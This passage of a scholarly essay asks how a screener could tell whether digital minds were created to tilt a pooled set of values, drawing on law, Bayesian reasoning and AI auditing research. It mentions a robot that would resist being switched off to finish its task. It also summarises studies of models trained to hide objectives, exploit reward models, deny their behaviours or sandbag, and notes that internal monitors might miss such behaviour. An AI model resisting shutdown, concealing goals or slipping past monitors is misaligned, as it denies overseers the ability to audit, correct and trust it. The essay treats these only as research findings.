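The firm's five directors may have had different reasons for making companions. Suppose they approve the surplus by three votes to two. One of the three wants to help V, and the other two believe a forecast that the companions will sell. Only one director has the forbidden purpose, but the motion would have failed without it. If instead the vote is unanimous, and two directors want to help V and would otherwise have voted no, the motion would still have passed three to two without that purpose, even though twice as many directors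 have it.

A screener who counts the members who held a purpose will therefore sometimes reach the opposite result from one who asks how the vote would have gone without it. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that legislatures rarely act from a single concern, and quoted its earlier statement that removing even a subordinate purpose might shift the whole consensus behind a law. The justices avoided ranking a body's purposes by asking only whether discrimination was a motivating factor, but they did not specify how many members must share a purpose.

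It does help somewhat with outsiders. The trial judge accepted that some residents who spoke against the housing may have been hostile to minorities, but found too little evidence that this hostility had motivated the village. By the same reasoning, shareholders who cheer for V at the annual meeting do not make V the firm's purpose. The screener would need evidence that the directors acted on the shareholders' views.

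Division of labour inside the firm creates a different problem. Suppose the board orders 100,000 companions to make money and never reads the specification. An engineer gives them V because she believes V is right, without knowing how many the firm will make. Nobody has tried to shift the combined values, but a screener who treats the firm as one person will think that person chose both the large number and the political value, and may infer a plan. A screener could also miss a real plan. A founder who wants to help V could hire engineers who already believe in it and give the board an inflated sales forecast, leaving everyone else with an honest commercial reason.

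For this reason it seems better to examine each decision separately. The screener can ask who actually decided the number, the values and the timing, and what each of those people knew about the others' choices. This will not always produce an answer, but it avoids assuming that the firm had a single purpose.

### Combining the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one explanation over another. To calculate it, the screener divides the probability of the finding if the creator is manipulative by its probability if the creator is ordinary. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is no help. If the findings are independent within each group, the ratios multiply:

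posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Suppose the screener believes, before looking at the companion firm, that one creator in ten is manipulative, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The screener then finds a plausible business case, a burst of production just before the count, and minds whose values match the founder's politics. The frequencies below are invented, and the chosen legal standard defines "manipulative."

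| Finding | Among manipulative creators | Among ordinary creators | Likelihood ratio | Probability of manipulation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible business case | 95% | 98% | 0.97 | 9.7% |
| Burst before the cutoff | 40% | 10% | 4 | 30% |
| Values match the founder's politics | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% |

The business case makes almost no difference because nearly all creators have one, including manipulators. The other two findings together raise the probability from about 10% to 56%, which is just enough for "more likely than not" and well short of "clear and convincing". The result also depends on guessed frequencies, because nobody has a register of proven manipulators from which to estimate them. If 30% rather than 20% of ordinary creators make minds that share the founder's politics, the probability drops to 46%.

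The calculation also assumes that, among ordinary creators, those with a burst of production are no more likely to have matching values. This is doubtful because the founder of a small firm may choose both the launch date and the product's personality, while a large firm has a production schedule and separate committees for the two decisions. Bursts and matching values would then tend to occur in the same innocent firms. If half of the ordinary creators with a burst also have matching values, instead of a fifth, then 5% of ordinary creators show both signs, not 2%. If 24% of manipulators still show both, the combined ratio is 4.8, not 12, and the probability of manipulation is 34%. In the extreme case where every creator with a burst also has matching values, in both groups, matching values add no evidence and the probability stays at 30%.

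Correlation can also make finding both stronger evidence than simple multiplication suggests, if manipulators usually do both things together and ordinary creators do not. If 36% of manipulators and 2% of ordinary creators show both, the probability that the creator is a manipulator rises to 66%. The screener therefore needs to estimate how often the findings occur together in each group, which is harder than estimating how often each occurs alone.

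The most common mistake will probably be counting one fact several times. Suppose three former employees report that the founder talked about V winning, and the screener gives each report a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, they raise a 10% suspicion to 75%. If all three employees are repeating one colleague's story, their reports count as about one report and raise it only to about 25%.

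### What happens when creators know the signs

Manipulators can learn what screeners look for and adapt. Suppose they spread production over the year and vary the minds' values a little, so that only 15% show a burst and 30% a match with the founder's politics. Suppose also that they have a business case as often as ordinary creators, whose behavior doesn't change. The ratios then fall to 1, 1.5 and 1.5, and the probability that a creator who shows all three signs is manipulative falls from 56% to 20%.

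A clean record also becomes less reassuring. Under the original figures, a creator with a business case, no burst and no matching values had a 3.5% probability of being manipulative, down from the 10% starting point. After manipulators adapt, the probability for the same record is 8.4%. The screener then learns little from whether the signs are present.

American lawyers have complained about this for decades. Stephen Rinehart, in a note in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change*, argues that legislators can no longer be expected to make their motives public, and that the Supreme Court placed an extraordinary burden on plaintiffs by focusing on purpose rather than effect. He offers a legal argument rather than data, and his subject is racial discrimination, but a firm with good legal advice would have at least as much reason as a legislature to be careful about revealing its motives.

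Ordinary creators may also change their behaviour, with less predictable results. If honest firms avoid bursts so as not to look suspicious, and only 3% still have one, the ratio for a burst rises back to 5. Checking for bursts would still miss the 85% of manipulators who no longer produce one. Honest firms may instead hurry because their customers want their companions to count, which would make bursts common and uninformative.

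Some signs are harder to remove than others. A manipulator can easily stop writing incriminating messages, but still needs a large number of minds to exist before the count and to hold V afterwards. Evidence of those facts will survive adaptation better, but it is mainly evidence of effect, and the purpose test requires more. Financial evidence is a partial exception. A manipulator who makes minds that nobody wants has to pay for them, and disguising the loss requires false customers or a hidden subsidy, which investigators may be able to find.

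### Auditing the minds

A screener can also examine the companions themselves for values that the firm has not disclosed. In the closest research, researchers have tested how well auditors can discover what somebody has trained into a language model, which is an AI system trained to produce text.

In an exercise published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model exploited errors in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and concealed this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

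The AI company Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Each agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help investigators read a model's internal activity. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The data search and interpretability tools were key to success, so a screener who can only talk to a companion would probably do worse. Even these figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers developed and tested them on the same exercise.

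One exercise with one model cannot show how audits perform in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to admit to it. Two of the behaviours resemble V: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when a user raises specific legislation. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second AI system to write many varied openings for the model to continue.

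Results varied widely around the averages. On one group of models, the investigator found the scepticism about regulation in one run out of 16 by chatting, and in 14 or 15 with the better tools. Models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. Against the hardest group, average success across all the tools was 22.2%, and most tools made the investigator less successful.

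Newer tools have improved some of these results. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. With it, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, about the same as with the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues report. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a tool that pushes a model's internal activity in the direction associated with honesty. It reports success rates of about 83% to 91%, but only for models trained on documents, which are easier to investigate.

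All these rates make auditing look more reliable than it would be for a screener. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right, but a screener who named ten political values and got one right would have a weak case. Every model in the benchmark also had a hidden behaviour, so the rates do not show how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none.

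A smaller test did include innocent models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human auditor, working with an AI agent, examine two benign models and three trained to sabotage their developer without hiding it. The auditor sorted all five correctly. But he also found some warning signs in the benign models, and was confident only that each was less than 50% likely to be a saboteur, which is weaker assurance than an innocent companion firm would want.

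Shenoy and colleagues also report figures that give a rough likelihood ratio. When they applied their add-on to two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0% of the answers described behaviour of that kind, compared with 15.8% of the answers from models with other hidden behaviours. A model trained to underperform is therefore only about twice as likely to give such an answer as a model with another hidden behaviour. The ratio can't be applied separately to each of a thousand answers from the same model, because the answers share whatever causes the errors.

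### Why a value in a mind does not show who wanted it there

Even from a perfect audit, the screener would learn only that the companions hold V. In the worked example, that confirms a finding already in the table, that their values match the founder's politics, so adding the audit as a fourth finding would count the same fact twice.

Values can also get into a mind by accident. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, point out that most work on self-describing models uses behaviours that researchers planted deliberately. In ordinary use, a developer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular job) may unintentionally change something else. A firm that trains a customer-support model on ordinary conversations may find that the model has become more willing to help with harmful requests.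 Yoshida and colleagues call such a change a side effect if it was not part of the training data's objective and appears only when someone tests the finished model.

To study how fine-tuning changes models, researchers collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public library of models, and compared each with the model it came from, using 1,523 prompts across 13 safety categories. They then trained add-ons to describe in words how each model had changed. These descriptions don't cover the reason for the change, so a model whose developer wanted it to help with harmful requests could receive the same description as one whose developer never thought about the matter.

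Their measurements concern safety, not politics, so applying them to V is an inference. But the companions could have come to hold V without the directors intending it. The firm may have trained them on conversations from a region where most people hold V. Customers may have given higher ratings to companions who agreed with them. A trait can even pass from one model to another through data that appear unrelated to it. In each case all 100,000 companions would hold V, and a screener who found it would learn nothing about what the directors intended.

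Comparisons are more informative than a single audit. If last year's companions came from the same data and did not hold V, something else changed, and the screener can look for the decision behind it. If the surplus companions hold V much more firmly than the ordered ones, shared training data cannot be the whole explanation.

Concealment is more suspicious than the value alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often admitted to their hidden behaviour when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. A companion that acts on V while denying it may have had similar extra training, which somebody presumably chose. But a firm may train companions to avoid politics for ordinary reasons, and a false denial might be a side effect.

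### Asking a mind why it exists

If a screener asks the companions why the firm made them, their answers will be weak evidence, though they deserve a hearing because they have the most to lose. The directors decided to make them before they existed, and a companion may contain no record of the directors' reasons. Similarly, people can't find out by introspection why their parents wanted a child, and most know only what their relatives have told them.

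Work on introspection in AI promises only access to a system's present states or mechanisms. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), suggests keeping the word "introspection" for a model's access to its own internal states, and the definitions he discusses are also limited to the present. A mind with perfect access of this kind could report that it holds V, but would still have to guess how it came to hold it.

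Present models do not clearly have even that access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. When researchers planted hints about the correct answer to a question, models used the hints, but their written reasoning acknowledged them only a minority of the time. People have similar trouble. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused those choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a test in which models seemed to read their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well, so the models could have passed without reading those states.

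Models do better at naming their maker. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four models that reason in writing before they answer named their model family correctly in 314 of 320 trials. Older models without that step were often confused. Adversarial prompts can also make models misstate their identity. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used such prompts, most of the models that claimed the wrong developer named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

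In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference for famous names in a different task. They showed ten models a set of texts and asked which of the ten had written each one. The models were right about 10% or 11% of the time, roughly chance. Up to 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Both results suggest that an uncertain mind may name the best-known maker, though recognising one's own writing is different from knowing one's origin.

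A model that correctly names its maker probably knows the answer only because its developer included it in the model's training or instructions, and a developer can supply a motive in the same way. The companion firm could train every companion to believe that it exists to comfort lonely people, and each would say so sincerely. A competitor who gained access to the firm's training data could plant the opposite story, so that the companions confessed to a political plot and lost their place in the base. Either way, 100,000 identical companions telling the same story provide no more evidence than one would.

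Pressing a mind for the truth can produce false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that when they steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on also produced many invented behaviours when they applied it to models that lacked the behaviours it had learned to report. With the add-on, an open copy of the 2025 model with a hidden objective reported 16 of its 52 trained behaviours, compared with two without it. But the model never stated the objective that connected them, which is the part most like a purpose.

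Emulations could be better witnesses, because an emulated person may remember agreeing to the scan, who funded it, and what the funder said about making copies. A screener could treat those memories much like a human witness's, as long as nobody had edited them. But the memories would stop at the scan, and the decision to make the ten-thousandth copy might have come years later.

The testimony of other minds is more useful as a lead than as proof. If a companion can recite part of an instruction that mentions the date of the count, the screener knows what to look for in the firm's files. The original document, with a date and an author, would be much stronger evidence than the recitation.

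## Tracing creation through contractors, released models and AI systems

In most of the examples so far, the people who wanted more weight for V ran the firm that made the minds, so a screener could connect their wish to the minds by finding the right document in the firm's files. But someone who wants V to prevail can also pay others to make the minds, encourage people who might make them anyway, or leave the work to an AI system. These intermediaries may have their own reasons or no relevant reasons, so the screener has to decide whose purpose explains the minds' creation.

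### What each participant knew and wanted

The simplest intermediary is a contractor who makes minds to a client's specification. The client chooses how many minds to make and what values they have, and the contractor wants to be paid. The client is the obvious creator for a purpose test, even if the contractor never learns what the minds are for.

A subsidised maker is more independent than a contractor. Suppose a developer sells minds that hold V because her customers like them, and she can afford to make 5,000 a year. A donor who wants V to win gives her an unconditional grant, and she then makes 50,000 a year. Only the donor has the forbidden purpose, and that purpose explains only the additional 45,000 minds.

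A political movement could also persuade customers to ask for companions that hold V. The maker is filling orders and each customer wants agreeable company, so only the movement cares how many such companions there are in total. A screener who excluded these companions would have to explain why the movement is allowed to persuade someone to support V but not to buy a companion that supports it. The best answer is probably that buying a companion adds a member to the population, whereas persuading someone only changes the mind of an existing member.

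When a developer openly releases a model that holds V, strangers make minds from it and decide how many to make, usually without thinking about V. The developer may have wanted V to spread, wanted a reputation, or not known that the model held V.

Finally, an AI system may make most of the choices after a short instruction. In that case, perhaps no human decided what the minds would value.

Real chains will mix these forms. Suppose a founder who wants V to have a majority gives $20 million to a foundation that works against loneliness. The foundation subsidises a studio that makes companions. Each companion costs $1,000 to make, of which the customer pays $600 and the foundation pays $400. The founder drafted the foundation's grant terms, which present agreement with V as a mark of quality. The foundation's director suspects why but deliberately doesn't ask. The studio's manager wants the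 subsidy and has no interest in politics. He tells the studio's AI system to meet the grant terms at the lowest cost, and it designs, trains and starts 50,000 companions that all hold V.

If the extrapolation base includes the companions, V's share rises from 48% to 50.5%. The founder did not make any of the companions directly, and the AI system that made them may have had no information that anyone would count them. Lawyers have several ways to connect the steps in such a chain.

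### Following the money

American election law limits how much one person can give to a candidate, so a rich donor has a reason to give through other people. The Federal Election Campaign Act forbids people from contributing in another person's name or knowingly letting someone else contribute in theirs. In *United States v. O'Donnell* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the ban covers a donor who funds gifts that other people make in their own names. The law also treats a gift earmarked for a candidate as coming from the original donor, even if it passes through an intermediary.

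In the worked chain, these rules would treat the founder as the source of the $400 if the founder had earmarked the gift for the studio, even though the foundation's name was on the cheque. If the founder had let the foundation spend the money as it liked, and the director had then chosen the studio independently, the rules would treat the foundation as the source. The rules identify only who paid. The founder might have paid for companions out of pity for lonely people, so the screener would still need evidence about V.

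These rules apply only when a donation is made under a false name or earmarked. Bostrom and Shulman write that campaign finance laws are based on the assumption that people are bad at coordinating, and may need revision when digital minds are good at it. Ten thousand copies of one mind could follow a single plan in which each gives the foundation a small sum it had earned itself, with no hidden donor behind them.

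In American tax law, the step-transaction doctrine lets courts treat several formally separate steps as one transaction. Courts use three versions of the test for when to do this, and they can lead to different results.

The binding-commitment version, the narrowest, joins an early step to a later one only if someone was already bound to take the later step. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a telephone company offered its shareholders rights to most of a new company's stock in 1961 and to the rest in 1963. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat the earlier offer as the start of a single distribution, because nothing had bound the company to make the later one. In the worked chain, this version joins the founder to the studio only if the foundation was already bound to pass on the money when it accepted the gift, so an informal understanding would not be enough.

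The end-result version treats the steps as one if they were parts of a single plan from the outset. *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987) concerned restaurant owners who exchanged their businesses for McDonald's shares and sold nearly all the shares within a year. The Tax Court treated the exchange and the sale as separate because it found that the owners had not intended to sell when they took the shares. This version fits the founder best, since he or she planned the whole sequence. But the screener has to prove the plan, and the founder set up the chain partly to make it impossible to prove.

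Under the interdependence version, a screener checks whether one step would have been pointless without the others. If the foundation has existed for twenty years and supports forty projects, the founder's gift makes sense without the studio. If the founder set it up last spring and the studio is its only grantee, the gift makes little sense alone. A screener can judge this from dates and accounts, without knowing what anyone privately intended, so this version may be the most useful of the three. But it can show only that the steps are connected, and someone who sincerely opposes loneliness might set up the same series.

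Ownership rules are meant to identify the person in control. British companies must identify anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. Suppose the founder owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the studio. British law attributes the whole 40% to the founder, whose majority stake gives them control of the holding company. Multiplying the percentages would give 24%, just under the threshold.

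But the founder in the worked chain owns no part of the studio. The foundation supplies 40% of the studio's revenue and could probably close it by stopping payment, yet government guidance says that ordinary customers, suppliers and lenders do not normally count as having significant influence. Grant-makers can fall outside the rule for the same reason. An ownership test would therefore identify the studio's investors, who may never have heard of V, and miss the founder. A screener could also test for dependence on one funder, but that would also catch many charities with a single large supporter.

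### Innocent helpers and people who avoid knowing

Criminal law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through others. In the English case of *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave poison to her baby's nurse and called it medicine. The nurse decided that the baby did not need it and left it on a mantelpiece, where a small child found it and gave it to the baby. The baby died, and the court convicted the mother of murder. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the law treated the death as the mother's own act because neither the nurse nor the child knew that it was poison.

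The doctrine fits the worked chain well. The studio's manager mistakes the grant terms for a quality standard, and the AI system carries out his instruction. If neither knows about the founder's plan, the screener can treat the founder as having made the companions. The child in the English case did not follow the mother's plan, which suggests that a founder need not foresee every link in the chain.

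Innocent agency usually does not apply when the intermediary understands the situation and chooses freely. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the dead man had freely and knowingly injected himself. Similarly, if the studio's manager learns exactly what the founder wants and carries on for the money, he is no longer an innocent agent. He knows the founder's purpose but does not share it, and the founder did not make the minds.

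English law has separate rules for accomplices, so this gap does not let everyone escape liability. A screener needs a similar rule. The screener could check whether anyone in the chain wanted to shift the combined values, and whether that person's contribution changed the minds' existence, number, values or timing. The founder meets both conditions whether or not the manager knows. It would be odd for the companions' place in the base to depend on how much a middleman had been told, and such a rule would prevent that.

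The foundation's director is a different case because he made sure not to know. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. To be wilfully blind, the company had to believe there was a high probability that a patent existed and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Carelessness or failing to notice a risk it should have noticed would not have been enough.

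The director meets this standard if he thought the founder probably wanted to help V and told his staff not to look into it. But meeting it doesn't satisfy a purpose test, because wilful blindness establishes only knowledge. The director may be indifferent to V and want only to keep a large donor. The finding mainly prevents him from defending the grant by saying that he had no reason to connect it with V.

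It may help in deciding how severely to treat him. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper with Max Kleiman-Weiner, defines degrees of blame for an outcome. The calculation begins with how much more likely the act made the outcome than an alternative would have. It then reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost the person more:

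blame = (probability with the act − probability with the alternative) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

Here, the larger *N* is, the less cost matters. A full assessment uses the alternative that gives the highest figure, and counts a negative difference in probability or a saving in cost as zero. Suppose that paying the grant raises the probability of a majority for V from 10% to 80%, that refusing would cost the director 20, and that *N* is 100. His degree of blame is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. If he had persuaded himself that the grant would raise the probability only to 20%, the figure based on his own beliefs would be 0.08.

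Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not think a person should always be judged by their own beliefs. In their example, a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warning prescribes it to a patient with a heart condition, and the patient dies. They would judge the doctor by the probability the doctor should have assigned to that outcome after reading the warning. Applied to the director, this standard would also cover carelessness, which *Global-Tech* excludes. It would be a reasonable basis for a fine, but not for exclusion.

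### When anyone can copy the model

Suppose the studio takes the founder's money, trains a model that holds V, and publishes it for anyone to use, but makes no companions itself. Over the next year, 250 strangers each make 200 companions from the model, and V again has 50.5%.

Most of the tools can no longer trace creation past the model's release. The strangers use their own money and names, and nobody has bound them to do anything. Publishing a model makes sense whether or not a particular stranger copies it, so the steps are not interdependent in the legal sense. The founder owns none of the strangers' projects. The strangers are also not simply innocent agents, because they decide for themselves whether to create a mind, even if they don't know about the founder's plan. The end-result version of the doctrine might still apply to the founder, but courts generally use it to combine steps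 that one party or a cooperating group has planned, and the founder has never met these people.

That leaves the fact that the founder could foresee the copying. Courts have considered similar arguments about products used to copy films and music. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hold the maker of a video recorder responsible for its customers' infringements, because the machine had substantial legitimate uses. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the Court decided that companies distributing file-sharing software were not liable merely for knowing that some users would infringe, but could be liable if they distributed it to promote infringement and took active steps to encourage it.

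A purpose test could draw the same line between seeking an effect and only foreseeing it. A developer who publishes a model for scientific reasons, expecting some of its copies to affect the combined values, only foresees that effect. If the founder publishes the same model to give V a majority, the founder seeks it. Strangers may make identical companions from the two releases, and the screener would have to treat those companions differently because of what someone they had never met wanted from the release.

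This is less strange if we separate why the companions hold their values from why they exist. Bostrom and Shulman, discussing who owes a new mind consideration for its welfare, use "creator" both for an AI's original developer and for whoever causes a particular instance to exist. The same distinction is useful here. The founder's purpose explains why the strangers' companions hold V, but not necessarily why there are 50,000 of them, since the strangers might otherwise have used another model. Excluding the companions would therefore remove more than the founder added. Correcting only for their values would come closer, though it would still be unfair to the individual companions.

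The strangers are hard to blame individually because no single one of them decided the majority. The same is true of the five firms that independently made minds for V. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which fishermen together exhaust a fishery. Each expects the others to overfish, so each can say that restraint would probably have changed nothing, and the individual degrees of blame may add up to much less than the whole. Treating the fishermen as a single agent restores the missing blame, because together they could have left enough fish. They leave open how to divide that blame among the fishermen. Treating strangers with no common plan as one agent would also attribute to them a purpose that none of them had.

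This leaves a large gap in any purpose test that requires intent. Requiring only foreseeability would close the gap, but the test would then cover nearly everyone who publishes a capable model, since almost any model has some values and somebody will probably copy it. A lineage test would avoid this problem because it can group the companions by their common base model, regardless of why that model was released. The screener would still need a record of the companions' descent or a way to detect it from the companions themselves.

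### How much of the work AI systems already do

Some researchers expect AI systems to design companions. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* in February and March 2025. They included 18 people who worked on digital minds, 18 who worked on AI research or policy, and seven professional forecasters. Most of the others were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, which excludes systems that might have political standing for some other reason.

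The median respondent gave a 20% probability that such a mind would exist by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Participants also estimated who would produce the minds that exist ten years after the first one, assuming that the first was a machine-learning system that existed by 2040. The median estimates were 65% for companies, 15% for governments, and 5% each for universities and open-source developers. If that is right, most minds will come from organisations with staff, contracts and accounts to which the legal tools can be applied. But the small share for open-source developers may understate the influence of released models, since a company can build on a model published by someone else.

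The survey did not ask what share of digital minds AI systems would produce, but several participants raised the subject themselves. They suggested that digital minds might become the main producers of other digital minds, that AI systems with goals their developers did not want might make some, and that copying might become the usual method unless regulation prevented it. Participants also noted that the primary producer may be unclear in partnerships and long development chains.

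A screener may care more about the question on deliberate creation, which asked participants what proportion of these minds would be made by humans who intended to create digital minds. The median answer was 37%, but the 52 answers clustered near none, half and all. On the median estimate, most digital minds would be by-products of other work or otherwise have no human who meant to create them. A developer who does not realise that a system is a mind can hardly have made it to win votes. The developer might still have given the system V, perhaps to influence the people who talk to it, and later discovered that the system itself counts.

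Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important, and they put more weight on participants' reasons than on the numbers. For AI producers, participants gave reasons but no numbers. Their remarks show that informed people take the possibility seriously, but don't establish how common such producers will be.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives more direct evidence of how much AI companies delegate today, with figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale used, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed, an AI system leads if it can complete most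 of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At the next and highest level, it works without a human. Anthropic said that Claude had not reached this level in any work the company measured.

If a studio delegated to the same degree, its manager would know the goal but not most of the choices made to achieve it. Supervision might not reveal those choices either. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents (AI systems carrying out tasks) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened, and a second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to humans. Those monitors look for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour, and an agent that gave a companion an unplanned political opinion might not trigger either.

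Anthropic produced the 26% figure about itself from internal messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The outside evaluation organisation METR has since had some access, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions. More broadly, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

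These measurements suggest that a screener will encounter minds whose design no human worked out in detail, and will have to ask what the AI system was trying to do. None of the measurements concerns making digital minds for customers or changing a vote.

### What it means for an AI system to intend something

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose a definition of intention that does not depend on whether the agent is human. Roughly, an agent intends to bring about an outcome by an act if, were that outcome going to happen anyway, the agent would do at least as well by acting differently. For example, Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus, who is sitting at a table with Sibella. Louis intends Rufus's death, because he would not bother with the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway. He does not intend Sibella's death, because he would still plant the bomb if only she were going to die anyway.

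The definition needs refining when either of two reasons would have been enough. If Louis wants both victims dead and would plant the bomb to kill either one alone, the simple test implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that together would remove his reason to act. That set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

This matters for the creators with two motives, whose batch of minds is worth *s* in sales and *p* as a way of shifting the result, and costs *c*. Making the batch is worth *s* + *p* − *c*, and doing nothing is worth zero. Guaranteeing only the political benefit, whether or not the creator makes the batch, removes the reason to make it if *p* ≥ *s* + *p* − *c*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *c*, and the creator then intends the political effect. If *s* and *p* are both greater than *c*, removing the reason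 takes both guarantees, so the creator also intends the political effect. If *s* is greater than *c* and *p* is not, guaranteeing the sales alone is enough, so the smallest set of guarantees that removes the reason doesn't include the political effect.

If creating a mind costs 10, a creator who values the sales at 8 and the political effect at 3 intends the political effect. A creator who values them at 11 and 12 also intends it. A creator who values them at 11 and 3 does not, even if the political effect was welcome. Ignoring ties, the definition counts a purpose that made the difference or would have been enough alone. This is wider than but-for causation and narrower than a rule that counts any contributing purpose.

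The answer also depends on which alternatives the screener considers, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the reference set. A screener who does not specify them can get either answer. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. For a maker of companions that hold V, a comparison with making no companions tests why the maker created the minds, and a comparison with making companions that lack V tests why the maker gave them V.

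*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this account and corrects some of its results. In its running example, a recommendation system wants a user to keep watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which counts as watching, but the system cannot cause this. Under the earlier definition of intending a particular outcome, the system intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, because that is its best possible result. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this because it lets an agent intend only what it believes it can affect.

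Their definition also separates an intended result from a side effect. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition does count the means to a goal as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and intends to resist being switched off if a shutdown would stop it from fetching the coffee.

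In the worked chain, the studio's manager gets the subsidy only if the companions hold V. If they were going to hold V without the training, he could skip it and still collect the money. He therefore intends them to hold V, as a means to the subsidy. He does not intend V to have a majority, because guaranteeing one would not change what he does. The founder does intend a majority, since guaranteeing one would make the $20 million gift pointless. A purpose test concerns the majority, so on these facts only the founder fails it.

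### Testing an AI system's aims

Ward and colleagues also offer a way to infer intention from an agent's behaviour rather than its beliefs. An observer makes an outcome certain and watches whether the agent changes course. They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end, so collecting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route and collected the coin.

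They then tried the method on GPT-4, a language model. When instructed to make the user say "banana", the model hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept going when the user mentioned an apple. When the instruction added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model tried to get the user to say "monkey" as an intermediate goal.

A screener could test the studio's AI system in a similar way, by running it again on the same instruction with an added statement that V already has a secure majority. This is an advantage over questioning a director. If the system still gives the companions V, the majority was probably not its reason. If it is told instead that the foundation will pay regardless, and it stops giving them V, the subsidy was probably its reason.

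The test can give misleading evidence of intent. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Read naively, this result implies that the model had intended the user to learn how to make it. But the model may not have recognised the instructions until the new sentence named the explosive, or the sentence may have made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. Telling the studio's system that V has already won could similarly make it suspect a political inspection and behave more cautiously.

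The theory behind the test assumes an agent that reliably adapts in the best way to changes in its situation, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models do this. Their formal model also covers only one decision by one agent. A chain with a founder, a director, a manager and an AI system has four agents and at least four decisions, so the screener has to apply the definition to each decision separately and connect the results by other means.

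### Whether the AI's aim belongs to someone else

Attribution is easiest in the banana case, where GPT-4 pursued the aim because someone had just instructed it to. If the manager told the studio's system to make V win, the screener could attribute the aim to him without deciding whether the system has purposes in any deeper sense. The doctrine of innocent agency would lead to the same result.

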